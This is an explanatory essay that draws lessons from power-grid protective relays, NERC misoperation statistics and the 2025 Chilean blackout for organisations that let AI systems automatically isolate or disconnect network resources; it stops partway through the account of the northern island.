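# When automated protection causes the failure it was built to prevent: lessons from power grids for AI defenders

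## What protection systems do and the two ways they fail

Automated protection disconnects part of a system, without waiting for a person, to limit damage to the rest. Power grids have depended on it for about a century. Devices called protective relays measure the current and voltage on lines, transformers and generators, and cut off damaged equipment within a fraction of a second. Organisations are now starting to give comparable powers to AI systems that defend computer networks, and each must decide what the defender may disconnect without approval. An attack can continue while the defender waits for someone to read its request, but a defender that never needs approval can shut down a healthy service because of a mistaken alarm. Protection engineers make the same choice for every line on the grid, and their long record of results includes blackouts that relays started or spread.

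### How a relay and a breaker clear a fault

Only air and insulators separate the bare metal conductors of a high-voltage overhead line from one another and from the ground. A fault is a short circuit across that gap. Lightning, a tree branch or a cracked insulator can cause one. Current flows through the new path, often at several times its normal level, and the voltage nearby drops. Heat and magnetic forces damage equipment as long as generators continue to supply current to the fault.

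Clearing the fault takes two kinds of device. The relay compares its measurements with its settings and sends a signal when the measurements indicate a fault. The circuit breaker, a switch strong enough to interrupt fault current, opens on that signal. Once the breakers at both ends of the line have opened, no current reaches the fault. This automatic disconnection is called a trip, and a relay can signal for one in less than a tenth of a second.

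The most common relay on transmission lines works by division. It takes the voltage V and the current I at its end of the line and computes the ratio Z = V/I, the apparent impedance, in ohms. Suppose the whole line has an impedance of 40 ohms. Under ordinary load the relay might measure 200,000 volts and 1,000 amperes, a ratio of 200 ohms. Then a short circuit occurs halfway along. The voltage at the relay falls to 100,000 volts, the current rises to 5,000 amperes, and the ratio drops to 20 ohms, which is the impedance of half the line. The ratio therefore indicates both that there is a fault and roughly how far away it lies. (Real relays also use the phase angle between voltage and current, which these round numbers ignore.)

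Protection systems limit the effects of faults but do not prevent them. GE Vernova's *The Philosophy of Protective Relaying*, a textbook chapter from the 1950s, argues that beyond a certain point it is more economical to let some failures occur and limit their effects than to spend more on prevention. Automated defence of a computer network starts from a similar premise, that some intruders will get in whatever the precautions.

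### Zones and backup

Engineers draw a protected zone around each line, transformer and generator. A fault inside a zone should open all of that zone's breakers and no others. Neighbouring zones overlap slightly, usually around a breaker, so a fault in the overlap opens more breakers than necessary. GE Vernova calls this "the lesser of the two evils", because a fault in a gap between zones would open no breaker at all.

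Any part of the chain can fail. The instruments that feed the relay may stop working, the battery that powers the trip signal may be flat, the relay may be defective, or the breaker may jam. Backup protection exists for these cases, but it helps only if the problem that disabled the primary relay hasn't also disabled the backup, so engineers try to put the backup at a different substation.

Three substations, West, Middle and East, stand in a row, with one line from West to Middle and a second from Middle to East. A fault occurs on the second line. The breaker at East opens, but the one at Middle jams, so current flows from West through the healthy first line into the fault. The backup relay at West measures this current but waits for a set time so that the relay at Middle can act first. When the time runs out and the fault is still there, the backup relay opens the breaker at West. This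 clears the fault, but it also disconnects the healthy line and cuts off any customers at Middle who have no other source.

A single relay commonly does both jobs, using three settings called zones 1, 2 and 3. Zone 1 reaches about 80 per cent of the relay's own line and trips at once. The remaining 20 per cent is a margin that keeps a small measuring error from tripping the line for a fault just past its end. Zone 2 reaches slightly beyond the far end and trips after a short delay. Zone 3 reaches well into the neighbouring lines and trips later still. On the 40-ohm line, zone 1 would respond to any ratio below 32 ohms, while zone 3 might respond to any ratio below 100 ohms.

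### Dependability and security

A protection system can fail to act when it should, or it can act when it should not. Dependability is the degree of certainty that it will avoid the first failure, and security is the degree of certainty that it will avoid the second. Defence against attackers is called "cybersecurity" here to distinguish it from this meaning of security.

The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, defines reliable protection in its online vocabulary as operating when required and not operating when not required (Electropedia's *reliability of protection*, 1995). A companion entry, Electropedia's *security of protection* (1995), defines security as the probability of having no unwanted operation "under given conditions for a given time interval". The conditions matter because ten years without an unwanted trip under light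 load are poor evidence of how protection will behave on a hot afternoon with two lines already out of service.

| | The relay trips | The relay does not trip |
|---|---|---|
| **Fault in its zone** | Correct trip: the fault loses its supply and the rest of the grid carries on | Missed trip, a failure of dependability: equipment burns until a backup relay disconnects a larger area |
| **No fault in its zone** | False trip, a failure of security: a healthy line goes out and its power moves to other lines | Correct restraint: nothing happens |

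A trip that comes too late counts as a missed trip. The North American grid regulator calls every wrong outcome a misoperation, and its statistics show how often each kind occurs.

Greater sensitivity moves events from the right-hand column of the table to the left in both rows. A faint fault, such as a conductor resting on dry ground, may draw so little current that the measurements resemble those of a heavy or uneven load. A setting low enough to detect that fault will also trip the line for some of those loads. *Dependability Versus Security* (Pond, Lu and Mack, 2009), by engineers from the utility National Grid and the relay maker Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, notes that a sensitive ground-fault setting of 0.5 amperes reaches 1,000 miles or more on lines of 230 kilovolts and above. Many utilities use such settings anyway, to clear faint faults quickly, and accept that routine switching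 or a small instrument error will sometimes trip a sound line.

Pond and colleagues also describe how utilities tend to arrive at their settings. A relay misses a fault, so the utility makes it more sensitive. After several quiet years, the line trips unnecessarily, and the utility reverses the change. Each time, the utility responds only to the latest incident, which is one cell of the table, and nobody weighs the two errors against each other. A company that loosens its network defences after a false alarm and tightens them after a breach will repeat this cycle.

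Redundant equipment also shifts the balance toward false trips. *Application of Advanced Wide Area Early Warning Systems with Adaptive Protection* (Cibulka, 2013) describes transmission lines in California with three redundant sets of relays, any of which can trip the line. An error in one set is therefore enough to cause a false trip, while a missed trip occurs only if all three sets fail to respond to a fault.

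Bae and Thorp, in *Detecting and Improving the Vulnerable Links in the Power Network*, hold that dependability and security each improve at the other's expense. Pond and colleagues argue that modern digital relays let engineers achieve both. These positions can be reconciled. Bae and Thorp are right about a relay with one measurement and one setting, because adjusting that setting can only make the relay more sensitive or more sluggish. The improvements that Pond and colleagues propose mostly add something new, such as a requirement that voltage must also have dropped before a sensitive current setting can cause a trip. This second measurement can distinguish a faint fault from an uneven load when current alone cannot. The engineer still has to choose a voltage threshold, so a smaller version of the trade-off remains.

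### Why designers preferred to trip too often

For most of the grid's history, engineers who had to choose favored dependability. GE Vernova advises generally accepting the risk of an unnecessary trip over the risk of a missed one. Its chapter bases this advice on past major shutdowns caused by one error or the other, in which failing to trip, or tripping too late, was "by far the worse offender".

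The physical case for the rule is strong. A fault that stays connected can destroy a transformer that takes months to replace, whereas an operator can often put a wrongly tripped line back into service within minutes. Delay also endangers equipment far from the fault, because generators on an alternating-current grid must turn in step and a lingering short circuit pushes them out of step. Clearing faults faster lets the same lines carry more power before the generators lose step. According to GE Vernova, some of the most serious shutdowns grew out of failures in fairly unimportant equipment that lacked proper protection.

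A false trip usually does little harm on a well-meshed grid, because the power that flowed along the lost line spreads over parallel routes. Operators follow the N-1 criterion, which means they run the grid so that the loss of any single line or generator leaves everything else within its limits. A false trip uses up that margin without customers noticing, and operators then rearrange generation to restore it.

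So the preference makes sense only when the grid can spare whatever the relay disconnects. A town at the end of a single line can never spare that line. A meshed grid can spare a line on most days, but not under stress. Barnes, Mate and Tabarez (2021), in *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid*, point out that grids are designed to withstand the loss of one element (the N-1 criterion), while defective or badly set relays can turn a single fault into the loss of several. They describe a disturbance in southern Idaho in the mid-1990s, when a fault on one line caused a false trip of a healthy parallel line. A third parallel line then overloaded and tripped. Frequency fell, and the system had to cut off several gigawatts of customer demand. The first trip was correct, and the N-1 margin would have covered it, but the grid could not withstand the false trip as well.

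Stress also makes false trips more likely, which is the weakest point in the traditional argument. In the earlier example, the 40-ohm line had a zone 3 setting of 100 ohms, and its ratio under ordinary load was 200 ohms, well above that setting. When a neighbouring line goes out, its power shifts onto this one, raising the current to 1,800 amperes and lowering the voltage to 170,000 volts. The ratio falls to about 94 ohms, which is inside zone 3 even though the line has no fault. If it stays there until the timer runs out, the relay disconnects a healthy line when losing it does the most harm, and the load shifts to the next line.

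Bae and Thorp reached a similar judgement from the record of disturbances in western North America. They found that the industry's heavy bias toward dependability prevents damage to equipment but works poorly on a strained network. Cibulka likewise regards the bias as suited to normal conditions and considers false trips dangerous when the grid is under stress. The older rule came from an industry that had seen more harm from missed trips, and the chapter offers no figures to show whether this was also true on heavily loaded days. The rule remains a reasonable default for a grid with margin to spare, but it does not help in a case like the Chilean blackout of February 2025, which began when protection disconnected a major line that had no fault.

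### AI defenders and the server that might be under attack

An AI defender is an AI system that detects suspected attacks on a computer network and can act against them. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, a proposed framework for governing such systems, report that security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's network, are beginning to delegate detection and containment to them. Fully unattended defence is not yet ordinary practice. Among the responses the framework covers, observing and alerting interrupt nothing. The others can be disruptive actions, meaning that they interrupt legitimate service if the defender takes them wrongly:

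- throttling, which slows the traffic of a machine or an account;
- isolating a machine by cutting its network connections;
- revoking an account or its credentials, so that a person or program can no longer log in;
- terminating sessions or running programs;
- changing a policy, such as an access rule that applies to many machines at once.

One scenario from that framework will serve as a running example. A defender with the power to isolate an important application server detects that files on it are being renamed in bulk. This may be ransomware, software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment for the key, and that often renames them as it goes. It may also be an approved migration, in which the organisation's own staff are moving data to a new system. In the version that Kang and colleagues describe, the defender isolates the server, ends the active sessions and freezes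 an account that the software relies on. The renaming turns out to be part of the migration, and the defender's response takes down a service that customers were using.

The same four outcomes apply to an AI defender. Isolating the server during a ransomware attack is a correct trip, and leaving it connected is a missed trip. Isolating it during the migration is a false trip, and letting the migration continue is correct restraint.

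The argument for dependability applies only partly to isolating servers. Ransomware can cause permanent loss if the encrypted files have no good backup, just as a fault can burn out a transformer, and the attack may spread from one connected server to others. If several identical servers share the work, isolating one does little harm, much as a meshed grid can manage without one line. If only one server runs the application, isolating it by mistake causes an outage, as a false trip does in a town supplied by a single line. Isolation is also a weaker remedy than a trip. Opening a breaker removes the energy that feeds a fault, but ransomware already running on an isolated server can keep encrypting the files stored there until something stops the program.

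Speed is also a less decisive reason to automate in computer security than in power grids. GE Vernova advises against relying on a human operator when important equipment needs quick and accurate protection, but says the relay should only sound an alarm when trouble develops slowly enough for an operator to correct it. A short circuit happens too fast for an operator to respond. Ransomware may take minutes or hours to encrypt a large server, which is long enough for an analyst at their desk to respond but perhaps too short for one who is asleep. A defender could therefore reasonably require approval for an action at noon but let the system take the same action on the same server without approval at three in the morning.

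Relays also usually get a clearer signal than AI defenders do. A short circuit tends to change current and voltage in recognizable ways, but bulk renaming can look much the same whether criminals or colleagues are doing it. The record that would distinguish them, an approved change scheduled for that night, is in a different system. A defender that can check the schedule has something like the second measurement that Pond and colleagues add to their relays. Without it, changing the defender's sensitivity only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

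Finally, an attacker can deliberately trigger an AI defender's protections, whereas lightning strikes regardless of a relay's settings. An attacker who learns that bulk renaming leads to isolation can rename files to make the defender take the service down.

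## Counting wrong operations

A utility needs to count both kinds of error over several years to escape the cycle that Pond and colleagues describe, in which each incident prompts a change of settings. North American utilities now have to keep such a count. An organisation that lets an AI defender disconnect things can copy much of their method, but it will need shorter deadlines and another way to find the cases where the defender failed to act.

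### What utilities must review

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets the reliability rules for the continent's high-voltage grid and works through six regional organisations. Utilities followed its rules voluntarily until 2007, when the US energy regulator approved the first legally enforceable set. The rule on wrong operations is NERC's *PRC-004-6*, the sixth version of the standard, which was still current in 2025. With some exclusions, it covers protection on equipment at 100 kilovolts and above. Sticht (2021), in *Investigation of Misoperations on the North American BPS*, a study for the US Department of Energy, sets out the procedure:

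1. After a breaker opens, its owner has 120 calendar days to determine whether its own protection equipment misoperated.
2. If another company's equipment may be responsible, the owner notifies that company. The second company has until 60 days after the notice or 120 days after the breaker opened, whichever is later.
3. The company whose equipment misoperated writes a plan to correct it and assesses whether its other protection systems, including those at other sites, need the same correction. If it does not intend to correct the problem, it must explain why in a formal declaration.

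The count of misoperations leaves out some errors. According to ERCOT's *Misoperation Review 2024 Q2* (2024), a slow trip during a fault counts as a misoperation only if the delay made the protection of at least one other piece of equipment operate. A trip that workers cause during on-site maintenance does not count. Utilities also judge all the relays that protect a line together, as one "composite" system. If one of two redundant relays fails to respond to a fault but the other trips the line, the composite system has worked, so there is no misoperation to report. Redundant relays, which make false trips more likely, therefore also keep some missed trips out of the statistics. In the *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025), protection engineers from WECC, the regional organisation for western North America, advise utilities to check every relay after each trip, even a correct one, because an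 unnoticed relay failure may cause a misoperation later.

The review also begins only when a breaker opens. Reviewers usually discover a missed trip because a backup relay has opened a different breaker.

### Five years of counts

NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) gives these totals for the whole continent. The rate is misoperations divided by operations.

| Year | Operations | Misoperations | Rate |
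|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18,296 | 1,170 | 6.4% |
| 2021 | 17,454 | 1,172 | 6.7% |
| 2022 | 17,809 | 1,154 | 6.5% |
| 2023 | 17,871 | 1,118 | 6.3% |
| 2024 | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6% |

In 2024 there was roughly one misoperation for every eighteen operations. Between 2020 and 2024 the misoperation rate fell by 12 per cent, which NERC considers statistically significant. Part of that fall came from relays operating more often in 2024, as the number of misoperations fell by only 7 per cent.

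The same arithmetic can make a region look worse for good reasons. In the Northeast, operations fell from 1,752 in 2023 to 1,559 in 2024 while misoperations rose from 145 to 191, raising the misoperation rate from 8.3 to 12.3 per cent. If operations had stayed at the 2023 level, 191 misoperations would have meant a rate of 10.9 per cent, so about a third of the increase reflects fewer operations. NERC thinks operations probably fell because of milder conditions, better tree trimming or investment in equipment, all of which are good for the grid. About half of the Northeast's misoperations happen when there is no fault, so their number doesn't fall when faults become rarer.

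ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025), which covers a region that includes Ohio and Pennsylvania, shows a seasonal version of this effect. Misoperation rates there are higher in the first and last quarters of the year, when there are fewer protection operations to divide by. A power plant's relays operate so seldom that a single misoperation can change the plant's rate sharply.

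NERC published its assessment of 2025 in June 2026. The American Public Power Association's summary (2026) covers generator outages and data centres but not misoperations. Regional figures for the year are mixed. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) puts the Texan misoperation rate at 6.0 per cent, up from 4.6, and says this is still below the continental rate. The continental rate was 5.6 per cent in 2024, so either it rose in 2025 or the comparison uses an earlier period. In the West, WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* counts 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations in the fourth quarter, or 4.3 per cent. For the Midwest, Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* projects a rate close to that of 2024, which was nearly 6 per cent.

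### Far more false trips than missed ones

Sticht found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category in NERC's data. The West publishes a finer breakdown. In 2024 it had 104 misoperations that came from errors in settings, logic or design, and WECC sorted them into NERC's six categories:

| Category | What the protection did | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary trip, during a fault | Tripped sound equipment because of a fault on something else | 70 |
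| Unnecessary trip, no fault | Tripped sound equipment with no fault to respond to | 25 |
| Failure to trip, during a fault | Left faulted equipment connected | 4 |
| Slow trip, during a fault | Tripped so late that other protection operated too | 4 |
| Slow trip, no fault | Responded too late to another dangerous condition, such as low voltage | 1 |
| Failure to trip, no fault | Did not respond to such a condition | 0 |

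That makes 95 false trips and 9 missed or late ones. The West also had 30 misoperations from broken or malfunctioning relays and 16 from failed communication links, all of them false trips. Across the three groups, 141 of 150 misoperations, or 94 per cent, were false trips.

WECC attributes the imbalance among the settings errors to the usual preference for dependability over security. That is probably right, but it can't be the whole explanation. None of the 30 broken relays produced a missed trip, though one might expect a broken relay to do nothing. The composite rule accounts for some of this, since a dead relay isn't counted if its twin works. Another reason is that faults are rare, so almost all of the time the only mistake a relay can make is a false trip.

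The 70 false trips during faults matter most for the spread of outages. In each, the grid was already losing one piece of equipment and then lost a healthy one too, the same combination that exhausted the N-1 margin in southern Idaho. An AI defender makes this error when it correctly detects an attack on one server and then isolates healthy servers nearby.

### Where the errors come from

NERC classes 43 per cent of misoperations in 2024 as related to human performance. Incorrect settings account for 26 per cent of all misoperations, and design errors and logic errors for 4 per cent each. The other 9 per cent are "as-left" errors, in which a crew finishes a job but leaves something wrong, such as an open test switch, a reversed wire or test settings still loaded in the relay. In the West, 57 per cent of misoperations were related to human performance, and incorrect settings alone accounted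 for 41 per cent.

All 104 of the West's settings, logic and design errors occurred on modern digital relays. WECC doesn't conclude that older relays were safer, because such errors tend to appear in new installations, and nearly all of those are digital. It suspects that unfamiliar configuration procedures and the departure of experienced engineers contributed. Both are likely when an organisation installs its first AI defender. A defender also has many settings that people can get wrong, including its alarm thresholds, its exceptions and its list of machines that it must never isolate. If someone forgot to remove a permissive test policy, that would be an as-left error.

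Unexplained misoperations are a bad sign even when they do no damage. ReliabilityFirst considers them likely to recur because the utility never found the problem. In Texas, they made up 17 per cent of all misoperations in 2025 and were increasing. Utilities could find some of the causes. WECC found that many had replaced a failed relay without finding out why it failed. ReliabilityFirst blames repeat misoperations partly on pressure to return equipment to service before anyone has diagnosed the first one.

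### Misoperations in larger disturbances

NERC also examines how often misoperations occur in disturbances large enough to report. They occurred in 34 of 60 transmission-related events in 2024 (57 per cent) and in 46 of 70 in 2023 (66 per cent).

A misoperation can start a disturbance, enlarge one that a storm started, or happen during one without changing its outcome, so these shares don't measure the proportion of disturbances that misoperations caused. To tell these cases apart, an investigator has to work out what the grid would have done if the protection had acted correctly.

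The reporting criteria also inflate the share. NERC's *2024 BES Misops Workshop Presentations* (2024) quotes one criterion as an unexpected outage, "contrary to design", of three or more facilities from a common disturbance. Protection that works as designed should seldom produce such an outage, so the criterion tends to select events in which protection failed. Misoperations figured in 198 of the 672 events of all kinds since 2019, or 29 per cent. That total includes events in which control rooms could no longer monitor their own grid.

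Most misoperations never lead to a reportable event. In 2024 there were 1,085 misoperations, and only 34 events involved any. Texas RE found that misoperations contributed to one categorised event in its region in 2025. Counting them is still useful, because a wrong setting that trips a spare line may later trip one the grid can't do without.

### Why NERC added an impact score

A misoperation rate counts a false trip on a minor line the same as a missed trip that destroys a generator. In 2024 NERC introduced the misoperation impact score to distinguish them. The score is a weighted sum of four factors: the equipment's voltage, the equipment's type, the cause of the misoperation, and the category (false, missed or slow). It runs from 0.3034, the least severe, to 1.0. An unknown cause raises the score because the problem may recur.

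ReliabilityFirst recorded a score of 0.94 in 2024 for a case in which protection failed to trip a generator connected at 345 kilovolts during a fault, which could have damaged the generator. The cause was an error left in place after maintenance or construction. The lowest score in the West between 2020 and 2024 was 0.44, for a slow response on a 115-kilovolt capacitor bank when there was no fault. The western average was 0.61.

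The score estimates how much harm a misoperation of that type could do, not the harm that followed. None of its four ingredients describes the state of the grid at the time, so a false trip on a cool night gets the same score as an identical one during a heatwave with two lines out of service. This is a serious omission when judging which false trips are dangerous. The scale also starts at 0.3034 and isn't designed so that a score of 0.9 is three times as bad as a score of 0.3.

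Engineers in the Midwest have assessed severity by asking which protection schemes do the most damage when they go wrong. Wernette's *MRO Publishes Updated White Papers on Protection System Misoperations* highlights breaker-failure schemes, which open the surrounding breakers when one breaker jams, and bus differential schemes, which protect the conductors where a substation's lines meet. Both can disconnect many lines at once. The counterpart for an AI defender is a change to an access rule that applies to hundreds of machines, and an organisation should score it as more severe than isolating any single server.

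In addition to NERC's numbers, one of its working groups is preparing an annual misoperation report for protection engineers that examines events in depth and is "not a metric-based report", according to a July 2026 update (NERC, 2026).

### What to record about an AI defender

Suppose a defender isolated the application server from the earlier example, and a reviewer has to decide a week later whether it was right. The reviewer will need to know:

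- what the defender observed, and which available sources it did not consult, such as the schedule of approved changes;
- what it did, at what time and to which machine, and whether a person approved it;
- which version of the model was running and with what settings, temporary ones included;
- which services stopped, for how long, and how many people lost access.

The reviewer adds a verdict, a cause and a correction to this, and checks whether the same error could occur elsewhere. The verdict has to rest on evidence other than the defender's own conclusion. If the defender labels the renaming as ransomware and the organisation copies that label into its records, the false trip is recorded as a correct one. Reviewers should be allowed to choose "unknown" as a verdict, and those cases should be counted separately. Otherwise, reviewers will tend to put doubtful cases in whichever category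 looks best.

The grid's 120-day deadline would be far too long for an AI defender, because one that isolates several machines a day could repeat the same mistake hundreds of times in that period. A better model is ReliabilityFirst's advice to utilities to identify a misoperation quickly and take steps to prevent a repeat, even if the full correction takes longer. For a defender, that could mean suspending its permission to isolate similar servers until someone has explained the first error.

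Early results will be weak evidence of reliability. A defender that has isolated 20 machines without a mistake might still have a true error rate as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Excluding a rate of 5.6 per cent would take 52 correct isolations in a row, and the result would apply only to the conditions in which they took place. A hidden failure, which is a defect that appears only under unusual conditions, could remain undetected after all 52.

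### Why most alarms can be false

Most of an accurate detector's alarms can still be false. In a hypothetical example, a defender examines a million events, such as logins and file changes, of which 100 belong to attacks. It detects 99 per cent of the attack events and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 99 | 1 | 100 |
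| **Harmless** | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

Of about 1,099 alarms, 99 are real, or 9 per cent. The false alarms outnumber the real ones because there are almost 10,000 harmless events for every attack.

The false-alarm rate divides the defender's 1,000 false alarms by all the harmless events, which gives 0.1 per cent. The misoperation rate divides wrong operations by all operations. If the defender isolated a machine at every alarm, about 1,000 of its 1,099 isolations would be wrong, a rate of 91 per cent. (NERC's method would also count the missed attack as one wrong operation.) That is about 16 times the grid's rate of 5.6 per cent, but a buyer who compared the grid's rate with the defender's 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate would think the defender more than 50 times as accurate as a relay. To match the grid, the defender could raise only about six false alarms in the million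 events, so its false-alarm rate would have to fall by a factor of roughly 170.

The misoperation rate can also change while the defender stays the same. In a month of heavy attacks, 10,000 of the million events might be hostile. The same defender would then raise 9,900 true alarms and 990 false ones, so 91 per cent of its alarms would be real. ReliabilityFirst's seasonal pattern is similar, with lightning in the role of the attackers. An organisation that judged its defender during the heavy month could give it wide powers, and the defender could then disconnect healthy machines for the rest of the year.

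The false-alarm rate has a weakness too, because it depends on what counts as an event. If a vendor logs every file access separately instead of grouping accesses into sessions, the number of harmless events multiplies and the rate falls, though just as many people lose service. Raw counts avoid this problem, and so does a third denominator, the amount of equipment. WECC divides misoperations by the number of lines, transformers and other elements in service. At 100 to 199 kilovolts, the West had 104 misoperations on 3,711 elements in 2024, or about three a year for every hundred elements. The equivalent for a defender is the number of wrongful isolations per hundred servers per year. A server's owner needs this figure more than the others, because it estimates how often the defender will wrongly take that server down.

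None of these figures helps much with the single missed attack, which is among nearly 999,000 events that raised no alarm. A reviewer who checked a random thousand of them would have about one chance in a thousand of finding it. A computer network may have no equivalent of the backup relay that exposes missed trips on the grid, so the first sign of the attack may be a ransom note or a call from a customer whose data has leaked. When an intrusion surfaces this way, the organisation should check the defender's records for what it observed at the time and count the case as a missed trip. The total number of missed trips will still be too low, because it leaves out undiscovered intrusions.

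## How one wrong disconnection becomes a blackout

On the afternoon of 25 February 2025, relays in northern Chile opened both circuits of a major transmission line that had no fault. Within about five minutes the whole national grid had lost power, cutting off 11,066 megawatts of demand. About 98 per cent of the population had no electricity, according to MercoPress' *Nationwide curfew decreed in Chile amid mass blackout* (2025), and the government imposed a night curfew and deployed 3,000 troops. Gonzales (2026) estimates from transaction data that economic activity fell by 35 per cent that day, though the economy recovered half of the loss in the following days.

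The line had been carrying about 1,800 megawatts, or 16 per cent of the demand lost in the blackout. An industry association quoted in pv magazine (2025) saw a structural problem in this disproportion. Three weeks after the blackout, the grid's operator, the Coordinador Eléctrico Nacional, published a 398-page fault study, *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025). Its relay recordings show most of the sequence to the millisecond.

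### Comparing the current at both ends of a line

Line differential protection measures current at both ends of a line, unlike the distance relays described earlier, which measure at only one. In a line without a fault, the current that enters at one end leaves at the other, apart from a small amount that the line absorbs. A short circuit on the line diverts current, so the two measurements no longer match. The relays at the two ends continuously exchange measurements and trip the line when the difference exceeds a threshold. A heavy load or a fault elsewhere creates no difference, because the current entering the line still leaves at the other end. Differential relays can therefore trip at once for a fault anywhere on the line.

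The method needs a communication channel, and it needs accurate timing. Chile's alternating current completes 50 cycles a second, so the relays have to compare measurements from the same instant. Suppose a healthy line carries a current I, and the relays compare measurements taken t seconds apart. They will calculate a false difference of

2 × I × sin(180° × 50 × t)

Each circuit of the Chilean line was carrying about 990 amperes. At that current, a timing error of one millisecond produces a false difference of about 310 amperes, and at half the current it produces 155. So the same error is more likely to trip a heavily loaded line than a lightly loaded one.

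### The repair that opened the line

Each circuit had two relays at each end, and either relay could open the breakers. At 13:35 the line's owner, Interchile, notified the operator that the main communications module had failed. The failure disabled the differential function in the first relay of each pair. The second relays used a backup channel and worked normally. AméricaEconomía's *ISA InterChile caused a mega-outage with an uninformed maneuver* (2025) describes a letter in which the operator explained to the regulator that it changed nothing because the protection was redundant and Interchile had not warned that any relay might operate improperly.

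That reasoning covered dependability but not security. If a fault had occurred, the second relays would have cleared it. But they could not prevent a false trip by the first relays, because the design did not require both sets to agree.

At 15:13 Interchile's staff restarted a controller in the communications equipment. At 15:15:41 the differential function became active again in the first relays at the southern end of the line. It ordered a trip nine milliseconds later on one circuit and eight milliseconds later on the other. The recordings show no sign of a fault on either circuit. At the northern end, one relay's differential function was still inactive, but a trip command from the southern end overrode that state and the relay opened its breakers.

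Interchile called the relay's operation unexpected and had not established its cause when the grid operator published the fault study. According to the relay's manual, the relay cannot detect certain differences in message delay without an external clock, and high currents can then cause a trip. This is a possible explanation, but nobody has shown that it is what happened.

The two organisations also disagree about whether the work needed permission. The operator says that Interchile worked on a protection system without notice or a work permit. Interchile says that it did a routine restart on a channel that was already out of service, and that this required no authorisation. The operator says that it would have reduced the flow on the line if it had been warned, and that Interchile should have disconnected the relays' trip outputs before restoring the function. Either precaution would have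 limited the harm from a false trip, even though nobody foresaw its cause.

### 1.6 seconds on the weaker path

A parallel 220-kilovolt route was carrying about 210 megawatts. When the 500-kilovolt line disconnected, the route had to carry nearly ten times as much. The last of its circuits to stay connected reached 2,800 amperes, 5.5 times its capacity. That implies the circuit could carry just under 200 megawatts at normal voltage.

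Power began to swing between the north and the south. The swings raised the current and lowered the voltage, so the ratio of voltage to current that distance relays calculate fell as it would during a short circuit. Some of these relays have a function that recognises swings and blocks tripping. On two of the four circuits, this function stayed active for just under a second and then switched off, and the operator has asked the owner to explain why. Three circuits tripped within ten milliseconds. The fourth then carried the whole flow, and its ratio fell into zone 1, the range in which the relay trips the circuit without delay.

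The grid had split in two 1.6 seconds after the first trip. Automatic equipment had reconnected the southern end of one of the 500-kilovolt circuits after 1.3 seconds, but the northern end was still open. By the time the northern end was ready to reconnect, the two halves of the grid were running at different frequencies, so the equipment correctly left the circuit open. A false trip is easy to reverse only while the rest of the grid is unchanged, and this grid had changed in less than two seconds.

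### Why the N-1 margin did not help

The grid met the N-1 criterion that afternoon. According to *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025*, a presentation by one of the operator's managers (Velar, 2025), the line was at 90 per cent of capacity and the system was stable. If one circuit had tripped, the other would have taken most of its power.

Both circuits tripped because their relays depended on the same communications module. This is a common-mode failure, in which several devices fail for one shared reason. The N-1 criterion treated the circuits as two separate elements, but the shared module meant they could fail as one. The operator has since ordered design changes to make the communication channels independent.

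The criterion also assumes that operators have time to restore the margin after each loss. Nobody can do that in 1.6 seconds.

Chile had an emergency plan for the loss of both circuits. Designed in 2020, it called for an automatic scheme to split the grid into two islands, sections that each run on their own generators. Five years later nobody had put the scheme into service. Peña reports in the newspaper Diario Financiero in August 2025 that a team of academics led by Claudia Rahmann of the University of Chile called the delay unjustifiable. A deliberate split could have come sooner than the accidental one. Velar attributes some of the later trouble to the 1.6 seconds of violent swings, which set off protective schemes on both sides before the islands formed.

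### The centre-south island, lost in seconds

The frequency of an alternating-current grid falls when demand exceeds generation. The centre and south, which made up about 70 per cent of the system, had just lost about 2,000 megawatts of imported power. Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers to restore the balance, removed 2,360 megawatts of demand there. That was more than the lost imports, so by simple arithmetic the island should have recovered.

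It didn't, because generators were leaving too. Velar puts the generation that disconnected earlier than expected at 1,450 megawatts, which would leave the island about 1,100 megawatts short even after the load shedding. The frequency, normally 50 hertz, steadied for a moment near 48.5 and then sank at about 0.3 hertz a second. At 47.5 hertz the grid's rules allow generators to disconnect to protect themselves. Many did, and the island collapsed about four seconds after the split. (The earlier fault study gives five.)

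Some of the load shedding also made matters worse. Small solar plants supply many of Chile's local distribution lines, and on some lines they were producing more power than customers used, so disconnecting those lines removed 83.5 megawatts of net supply. Large industrial customers shed only 41 per cent of what they had committed to, according to the figures reported by then. Another part of the scheme shed more than required, which reduced the overall shortfall to about 220 megawatts. In March the operator did not know whether that shortfall had been decisive.

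By October, Velar had shown a simulation in which all protection worked correctly and the centre-south island survived. *Dynamic Behaviour and Instability During the 2025 Chilean Blackout* (Velar, Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) describes two simulations. The first recreated the real event, using a model calibrated against recordings from the grid. In the second, generators stayed connected for as long as the rules require and the emergency schemes worked. The country still split into two islands, but a system-wide collapse could "likely have been avoided". Rahmann's team, whose report Peña summarises, concluded that both islands could have survived.

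These results come from the operator's engineers or from academics it commissioned, and an operator has an interest in finding that other companies' equipment failed. The regulator has fined the operator's directors as well as Interchile and two other transmission companies, according to CNN Chile's *SEC posterga hasta julio alza en cuentas de luz*. But the academics also criticised the operator, and Morel's *SEC multa a dos empresas de energía* reports that the regulator penalised two generating companies too. The figures for lost imports and shed demand also support the finding, so it looks sound for the centre and south. However, the second simulation corrects everything at once, so it doesn't establish whether the early generator trips alone would have been enough to bring the island down, or how much the faulty load shedding contributed.

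### Two accounts of the northern collapse

The northern island, by contrast, had more generation than it could use, and its frequency rose above 51.6 hertz. Emergency schemes and the power plants' own protection disconnected about 1,283 megawatts of generation, which brought the frequency back within limits. But the voltage stayed too high, at 240 to 250 kilovolts on the 220-kilovolt network.

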